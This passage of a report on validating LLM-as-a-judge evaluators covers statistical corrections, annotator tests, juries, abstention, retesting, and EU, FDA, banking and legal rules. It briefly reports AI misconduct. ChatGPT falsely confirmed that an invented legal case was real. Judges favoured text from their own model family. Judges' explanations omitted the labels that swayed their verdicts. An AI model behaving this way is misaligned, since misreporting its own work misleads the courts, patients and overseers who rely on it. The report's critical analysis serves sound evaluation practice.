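If the judge flags more of the labelled letters than of the rest, the labelled sample probably contains slightly too many errors, and both versions lower the estimate. The tuned version limits how far the judge can move it. For m labelled and n unlabelled letters, an error rate θ and an overall flagged share p, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the best setting as:

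λ = n / (n + m) × θ(recall − p) / (p(1 − p))

Suppose clinicians label 1,000 of the 10,000 letters and find errors in 5.2%. The judge flags 24.5% of these letters and 23.5% of the other 9,000, a difference of 1.0 percentage point. The plain estimate subtracts the whole difference from the clinicians' 5.2%, which gives 4.2%. The tuned estimate first multiplies the difference by λ, about 0.17 here, which gives 5.0%.

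The next table applies Chen and colleagues' variance formulas to the hospital's judge, assuming 1,000 randomly chosen expert labels and unlimited judge labels.

| Method | 95% margin around a 5% error rate |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±1.4 points |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | ±2.5 points |
| Tuned version | ±1.3 points |
| Correction for recall and specificity | ±3.5 points |

Two of the three methods that use the judge do worse than ignoring it, because false alarms outnumber real errors so heavily that the flags add more noise than information. The tuned version limits this noise by giving the flags little weight, and it needs about 13% fewer expert labels. If half of the letters were faulty, it would need about half as many labels with the same judge, so the method is better suited to questions such as which of two models wins more often than to questions about rare errors.

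Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the plain version always has a smaller variance than the correction, and that no method can beat the tuned version for yes-or-no labels without further assumptions. Both results require the labelled letters to be a random sample of the same batch. With the correction, however, the hospital can keep using one set of labels for later batches as long as recall and specificity stay the same.

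The correction can beat expert labels alone when the judge is better or the task is easier. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another general benchmark.

### Comparing the judge with another expert

The alternative annotator test checks whether the judge could replace one of the experts. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) recommends using at least three experts and 50 to 100 texts. Nagl and colleagues applied the test to German exam solutions, and two judges passed it on the solutions written by humans.

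The test leaves out one expert at a time. For each text, it compares the judge's agreement with the remaining experts and the left-out expert's agreement with them. Let A be the share of texts on which the judge agrees with them at least as well as the left-out expert does, and B the share on which the left-out expert agrees at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both. The judge beats that expert if a paired t-test shows that:

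A > B − ε

The allowance ε reflects the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. After a correction for running several tests, the judge passes if it beats at least half of the experts.

With an allowance of 0.2, a judge can pass while being clearly worse than the people it would replace. Suppose the judge is closer to the other experts on 5 of 100 letters, the left-out expert is closer on 12, and the two tie on the other 83. Then A is 0.88 and B is 0.95. The judge beats this expert with an allowance of 0.2 (p ≈ 0.001) but not with 0.1 (p ≈ 0.23).

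Rare errors cause a worse problem, because the test can favor a program that misses all of them over a judge that catches most. If five of 100 random letters are faulty and three clinicians always agree, a program that flags nothing disagrees with them on only five letters. B then exceeds A by only 0.05, so the program passes easily. The hospital's judge, which catches 90% of the errors, would disagree with the clinicians on 19 or 20 letters, mostly through false alarms, and would almost certainly fail. Calderon and colleagues propose reweighting the texts when one label is much more common than the other. If the faulty letters together counted as much as the faultless ones, the program would fail.

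The original test also needs the same experts to label many of the same texts, which is difficult when clinicians share the work between shifts. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove this requirement. Their procedure repeatedly resamples the texts, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one of the three with the judge's label. The judge passes if Krippendorff's alpha for the mixed panel is reliably above:

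Human alpha − 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

If the clinicians' alpha is 0.70, the mixed panel's alpha has to stay above 0.67. The program that flags nothing fails this version, because putting it on a panel of clinicians who always agree lowers alpha from 1 to about 0.48.

Omar and colleagues ran the test on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, and judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. About 100 texts were often enough. The test worked well on one dataset with known correct labels, where it passed eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as the average person and none of the 36 that were less accurate. Omar and colleagues advise against using it when human alpha is below 0.2, since even random labels can pass when people barely agree. Like the original, the test can't detect a mistake that the judge and the clinicians share. It also doesn't measure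 recall, so the hospital would still need its count of missed errors.

### Whether a jury would catch more

A majority vote of three judges can catch errors that one judge misses, but only if the judges miss different errors. Suppose each judge has a recall of 0.90, so it misses 50 of the 500 faulty letters. If their misses are independent, the majority formula from the MedJUDGE example gives a miss rate of 2.8%, or 14 letters. Now suppose that 30 of the 500 letters contain an error that none of the judges recognises, such as a dose that was standard when their developers trained them but is now outdated. Each judge also misses another 20 letters, independently of the others.

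| | Faulty letters missed, of 500 |
|---|---|
| One judge | 50 |
| Three judges, independent misses | 14 |
| Three judges, 30 shared misses | 32 |
| Any number of judges, 30 shared misses | At least 30 |

The correlation between two judges' misses is about 0.57 in the shared case. A fourth or fifth judge would cost more and catch at most two more letters. Sending a letter to a clinician whenever any one judge flags it wouldn't find the 30 letters that all the judges miss either. If three judges' false alarms were independent, this rule would also flag nearly half of the faultless letters. Similarly, the jury in Essen did no better than single judges because all its members favoured model-written text.

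Judges from different developers may share fewer mistakes, but the hospital has to measure this on expert-labelled letters. Voting over several prompts for one model helps less. In experiments by Omar and colleagues, voting raised the share of passes from 37.3% with a simple prompt to 41.3%.

A jury can't replace the expert labels. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that judges' scores alone generally aren't enough to determine how good the candidates are, however many judges there are. With yes-or-no scores, the judges can still rank the candidates correctly if they treat all candidates consistently. With three or more score levels, even the ranking may be impossible to recover without further assumptions.

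### Referring uncertain letters to a clinician

A judge could also abstain when its confidence is low and refer the letter to a clinician. This is worthwhile only if the referred letters contain errors more often than the other letters it passes. Suppose the judge refers 1,000 of the 7,650 letters it would have passed. If it chose them at random, they would contain six or seven of the 50 missed errors. If they contained 30, the judge would pass 20 faulty letters instead of 50. But clinicians would then have to read 3,350 letters, which exceeds the hospital's limit of a quarter.

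The hospital should test abstention on its own letters before relying on it. Most of the judges that Philipp and colleagues tested on German medical questions almost never abstained, even though the rubric allowed it. The hospital could also use disagreement between judges as a trigger, since it was a useful sign in the financial study by Luan and colleagues. Neither method will identify the 30 letters on which every judge is confidently wrong.

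A stronger method is to have a person label the text too. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta checks AI agents that answer customers for businesses. A reviewer and the judge label each sampled conversation independently, and a senior reviewer who sees both labels settles any disagreement. For one agent, the judge alone found 53.8% of the conversations in which the agent had completed the customer's task, reviewers alone found 73.1%, and the combined process found 76.9% and had the highest precision. Luo and Gao report no confidence intervals. The process saves little expert time on the texts it covers, so the hospital could use it for audits but not for every letter.

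### When to test again

Meta's experience also shows why a judge needs regular testing. The company had used a panel of judges for more than a year, and measurements of the panel's separate parts looked acceptable. When auditors first checked the whole system's verdicts on live conversations, J for detecting failures of the agent's own ability was −0.022, no better than chance. J rose to 0.55 by the final audit, after changes to the judges, the guidelines and the training of reviewers. Luo and Gao recommend measuring J again after any change to the product, traffic, guideline, reference process, prompt or model.

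What the hospital has to redo depends on what changed.

| Change | What the hospital can keep | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| New judge or new prompt | The labelled letters | Run the new judge on them |
| New letter-writing model | The definition of a harmful error | Label a sample of the new letters |
| New clinical guideline | Labels on matters the guideline doesn't affect | Have experts relabel the other letters, then rerun the judge |

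Replacing the judge is the easiest change because, as Fiedler notes, it requires no new expert labels. The hospital should keep some labelled letters from its developers, because a team that keeps adjusting the prompt to the same letters will eventually have one that scores well only on those letters. Small differences between judges will also remain uncertain. If the new judge catches five errors that the old one missed but misses ten that the old one caught, the difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.30).

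Unannounced model updates and gradual changes in the letters can also lower recall, and the correction based on flags alone would then make the letters appear to be improving. To detect such a fall, clinicians could read 300 randomly chosen passed letters a month. They should find about two faulty letters if recall is 0.90 and about eight if it has fallen to 0.60. Starting an investigation when they find six or more would detect that fall in about 78% of months and raise a false alarm in fewer than 2%.

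## What regulators require of an automated evaluator

The main legal regimes in medicine, banking and law have no separate rule for LLM judges. The rules that apply to a judge depend on how people use its verdicts. In the European Union, a judge that scores mortgage applicants is a regulated system. A judge that filters the answers of a diagnostic device may be part of a regulated system. A judge that scores a sample of those answers for a validation report only supplies evidence, and the company that relies on the report bears the legal duty.

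### Which uses are high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, so a bank and a benchmark builder that use the same model as a judge can have very different duties.

Under Article 6(1) of the Act, AI is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law requires an outside body to assess. Many medical devices are in this group. Under Article 6(2), AI is high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, which includes:

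- triage of emergency patients, and public authorities' decisions on who is eligible for healthcare
- assessment of a person's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and pricing of life and health insurance
- help for a court in interpreting facts and law or applying the law to a case, and similar uses in out-of-court dispute resolution
- grading of students

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved their start date for Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For regulated products such as medical devices, the start date is now 2 August 2028.

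| Use of the judge | Its role | Likely status under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Scores mortgage applicants | The regulated system | High-risk |
| Grades real law students' exams | The regulated system | High-risk |
| Blocks dangerous answers inside a medical device | Part of a regulated system | High-risk if an outside body must assess the device |
| Scores a monthly sample of loan memos to find weak ones | Evidence | Not high-risk if the scores don't affect applicants |
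| Scores models on a legal benchmark | Evidence at most | Not high-risk |

The row on exams shows that a system's risk classification depends more on its use than on its technology. The judge that Nagl and colleagues tested on German exam solutions was a research tool, but a law school that used it to mark its students would be operating a high-risk system.

It can be difficult to tell whether a judge inside a medical device is a "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, explains that such a component must be intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. Quality control unrelated to safety doesn't count. A judge that holds back answers with a dangerous dose would therefore seem to qualify, while one that checks the same answers for readability would not. The provider determines the intended purpose, so it has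 some room to present a safety filter as a convenience, but its instructions and advertising also count as evidence of that purpose.

The invented hospital's judge, which selects the letters clinicians read, is harder to classify under the Act. Software that explains existing test results to patients may not be a medical device, and letters to patients aren't on the Annex III list. The Act's high-risk requirements might therefore not apply to the judge, even if it let 50 faulty letters through.

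Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that don't materially influence a decision, such as those that do a narrow procedural task. A judge that checks whether a loan file contains a payslip could be exempt. The exemption never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, so a judge that rates an applicant's risk could not qualify.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) interpret these rules but aren't binding. The Commission reads "creditworthiness" more narrowly than the word suggests. According to the law firm Skadden's summary, *AI Act Update* (2026), a credit check is high-risk when it determines access to essential services, which include bank accounts and mortgages but not premium credit cards. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI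 systems* notes that the drafts also cover complex and agentic systems, which matters when a judge is one component among several. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

### What the high-risk duties would mean for a judge

Suppose a European bank prompts a general-purpose model to score mortgage applications from 1 to 5. Under Article 25, a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose takes on the duties of a provider, so the bank can't leave compliance to the model's developer.

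Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires testing before the system goes into service, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined in advance. The Act doesn't specify the metrics or the thresholds, so the bank might set a minimum recall for applications that its credit experts consider unaffordable, and a maximum share of sound applications that the judge may mark down.

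Article 10 requires relevant and sufficiently representative test cases and an examination for bias. The bank doesn't control the model's training data, so in practice this duty mostly concerns the cases it tests with. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect bias when strictly necessary and with safeguards. The July amendment extends this permission to organisations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI, so a hospital could also use such data to test a judge that isn't high-risk.

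A representative set of applications would now include some written with AI. Dussert cites a hiring study by Xu and colleagues, covering 2,245 profiles in 24 occupations, in which model evaluators favoured applications written by their own model family. The measured bias was 67% to 82%, depending on the model. If the bank's judge has the same bias, an applicant could benefit from writing a covering letter with a model from the same family as the judge, and a test set of human-written letters would not reveal this.

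Article 12 requires automatic logs, and Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to keep them for at least six months. To reconstruct a disputed score, the bank would need the judge's version, its prompt, the application as the judge received it and the verdict.

Article 14 requires that people be able to understand the system's limits, avoid over-relying on it and override it. An employee who sees only the applications the judge rejected can't override a wrong approval. The bank could meet this duty better by also sending the employee a sample of approvals, with the judge's score hidden until the employee has assessed the application.

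Dussert argues that biased judges make it hard to satisfy Articles 9, 10, 13 and 14. In places, this goes further than the text of the articles. Article 13, for instance, requires information about the high-risk system itself, not about every tool used to evaluate it. Using a biased judge only to supply evidence doesn't breach these articles, but it may leave the provider unable to show that its system complies. Dussert is right that a single audit can't satisfy Article 9, which calls for risk management throughout a system's life, but regular review doesn't require a judge to score every reply.

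### US rules on medical devices

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The law exempts administrative software. It also exempts some tools that advise clinicians, if the clinician can review the basis for the advice and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. A judge that scores a benchmark is not a device, but one that filters the drug warnings shown to a physician might be, because the physician can't review a warning that has been filtered out.

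The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also authorise changes to an AI device in advance, through a "predetermined change control plan". In guidance finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the FDA asks the manufacturer for three documents: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol should include acceptance criteria. If a change follows the authorised plan and meets those criteria, the manufacturer can release it without a new submission.

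If a manufacturer uses a judge to test whether an update meets the criteria, the judge may miss more of one model's errors than of the other's, as in Fiedler's comparison. Suppose the old model gives 50 wrong answers in 1,000 and the judge catches 80% of them, so it flags 40. The new model gives 80, but they are subtler and the judge catches only 40%, so it flags 32. Leaving false alarms aside, the update appears to reduce errors by a fifth when it has increased them by 60%. The manufacturer would need experts to label some of the new model's answers before relying on the judge.

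The FDA's guidance isn't binding and sets no level of agreement for an automated evaluator. In September 2025 the agency asked for public comments on measuring how AI devices perform in actual use, including how to detect a decline and what should trigger a response. Those questions apply directly to a judge that monitors a device, but a request for comments creates no duties.

### Banking guidance that leaves out generative AI

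For 15 years, US banks managed the risks of their models under guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a conventional statistical credit-scoring model but not a language-model judge that reviews a memo about the same borrower.

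The guidance leaves banks to use their own risk management to determine suitable controls for tools outside its scope. It isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, and it is mainly relevant to organisations with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the agencies left generative AI out because it changes too fast for a fixed framework, and that banks still need to govern it.

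A bank could still apply the guidance's principles to a judge by analogy:

- Validation normally comes before first use, and its rigour depends on how the bank uses the model and how much is at stake.
- Extending a model to a new purpose calls for further analysis. A judge validated on internal summaries would need new tests before it screened replies to customers.
- Critical review should come from experts with enough independence and standing to force changes, so the team that built a memo-writing system shouldn't be alone in approving its judge.
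- The bank should consider risks that several models share. This applies to a jury whose members make the same mistakes.

Outcomes analysis, which compares a model's output with what later happened, is the hardest principle to transfer. A bank can compare predicted defaults with actual ones, but no later event shows whether a memo explained the risks clearly. For that, the bank has to use ratings from experts, who often disagree. The guidance refers to a bank's own "established performance thresholds" but doesn't supply any.

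The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued the same guidance to national banks in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which promised a request for information on generative AI. In November the OCC issued a framework that, unlike the guidance, covers generative AI, under the name "Super Intelligence", a term from a recent executive order. The framework is for the OCC's examiners. Banks don't have to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

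The framework in OCC (2026) ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure, not to how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, a small judge whose "pass" sends a reply straight to a customer needs stronger controls than a powerful one that comments on drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

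Banks can therefore expect questions about their judges even without a binding rule. By June, regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, now have their own questions and risk tiers, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

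### Credit decisions and their reasons

Credit law applies regardless of the technology a lender uses. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination on grounds that include race, sex, age and marital status. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires a lender that rejects an applicant to give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, and the official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

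A judge's written explanation may not meet that standard. In the experiment by Marioriyad and colleagues, labels changed the judges' verdicts but never appeared in their explanations. If a judge's low score leads to a refusal, the lender would have to check that the factor given in the explanation affected the score before citing it in the letter, for example by removing the factor and running the judge again. If the lender uses the judge only to audit memos after the decisions, the judge's explanations are not reasons for refusing anyone.

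It is less clear how far the US Act covers neutral practices that affect groups unequally. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove claims over such practices from Regulation B. Direct discrimination would remain illegal, so a lender would still have reason to run tests like those by Agarwal and colleagues.

In Europe, the rules on automated decisions may cover a language-model judge's score even when a person signs off on the final decision. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. The same rule could apply to a language-model judge if a loan officer almost always follows its score. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions based on high-risk systems.

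### Lawyers, courts and arbitrators

Lawyers remain responsible for what they file, whichever tool they used to check it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases it had supplied was real, and it wrongly replied that it was. The lawyer had in effect used a model to judge its own output, without giving it a source to check against. A federal court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they stood by the invented cases after the court questioned them.

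Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), how much a lawyer must verify an AI tool's work depends on the tool and the task, and a lawyer can rely more on a tool they have tested. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts may not have to read them all if they have already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set and found them accurate. The opinion is advisory, and it doesn't specify how many contracts to check or how many errors are acceptable. The same approach could reasonably apply to a language-model judge that checks the summaries, but the test would need to include summaries with errors to show whether the judge catches them.

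Grading legal text is different from helping to decide a dispute. The language-model judges in *Magis-Bench* score models' exam answers, and no litigant's rights depend on the result. If a court used the same software to score the two sides' arguments before ruling, it would be using AI to apply the law to a case, which Annex III lists as high-risk. Under the Act's introductory text, AI may support a human judge's decision but must not replace it. Purely administrative work, such as removing names from published judgments, is excluded from the high-risk category.

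Annex III also covers arbitration when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' 2025 guideline advises arbitrators not to hand their decision-making power to AI, but it is binding only if the parties or the tribunal adopt it. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for some construction disputes, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft award. Agreement studies like those described earlier could test the draft, but they wouldn't show whether the human arbitrator notices when it is wrong.

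A party might also offer a language-model judge's score as evidence, for instance to show that an adviser's reports were careless. In US federal courts, expert evidence must rest on reliable methods, and courts often ask for a method's known error rate. Proposed Rule 707, published for comment in August 2025, would apply the same reliability test to machine output that a party offers without an expert. Neither the existing rule nor the proposed one sets a maximum error rate.

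### Whether existing duties already require validation

Much of this law already suggests that systems should be validated for their intended use, even where it doesn't mention language-model judges. The EU requires high-risk systems to be tested against limits set in advance, and the FDA expects acceptance criteria to be set before a planned change. A US lender can't give accurate reasons for refusing credit if it doesn't know what determines the score. In each case, a judge's agreement with experts on some other task would be poor evidence that it is suitable for the intended use.

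Payzun and colleagues take a similar view of finance. They would treat a new underlying model as a controlled change that requires new tests on accepted cases, known failures and high-risk situations. They cite model-risk guidelines as support, but in the United States these now apply only by analogy, because SR 26-2 excludes generative AI.

However, none of these rules specifies how much agreement is enough. The judge that Collaco and colleagues tested at the Mayo Clinic caught 90% of the faulty answers, but the rules don't establish whether that is acceptable. One hospital could require 85% and another 95%. A company could also measure its judge privately and then adopt a minimum that the judge already meets.

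This objection leaves the duty to validate in place but makes it hard to enforce. A regulator can easily fault a company that has no test, but a company with a weak test can argue that its limit was "appropriate".

A single legal minimum could let worse judges pass. If the minimum were for AC1, the lax judge described earlier could pass and the sensitive one could fail. If it were for recall alone, a program that flags everything would pass. A more workable rule would require the company to set its own limits before testing, as the invented hospital did, and to keep the expert-labelled cases for inspection.

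In the EU, technical standards could supply some of this detail, since a provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. But according to the July amendment, delays in preparing those standards are one source of the compliance burden the amendment was meant to ease. The Commission also plans guidelines on the high-risk requirements, which could explain what "appropriate" accuracy means for a system that evaluates text.
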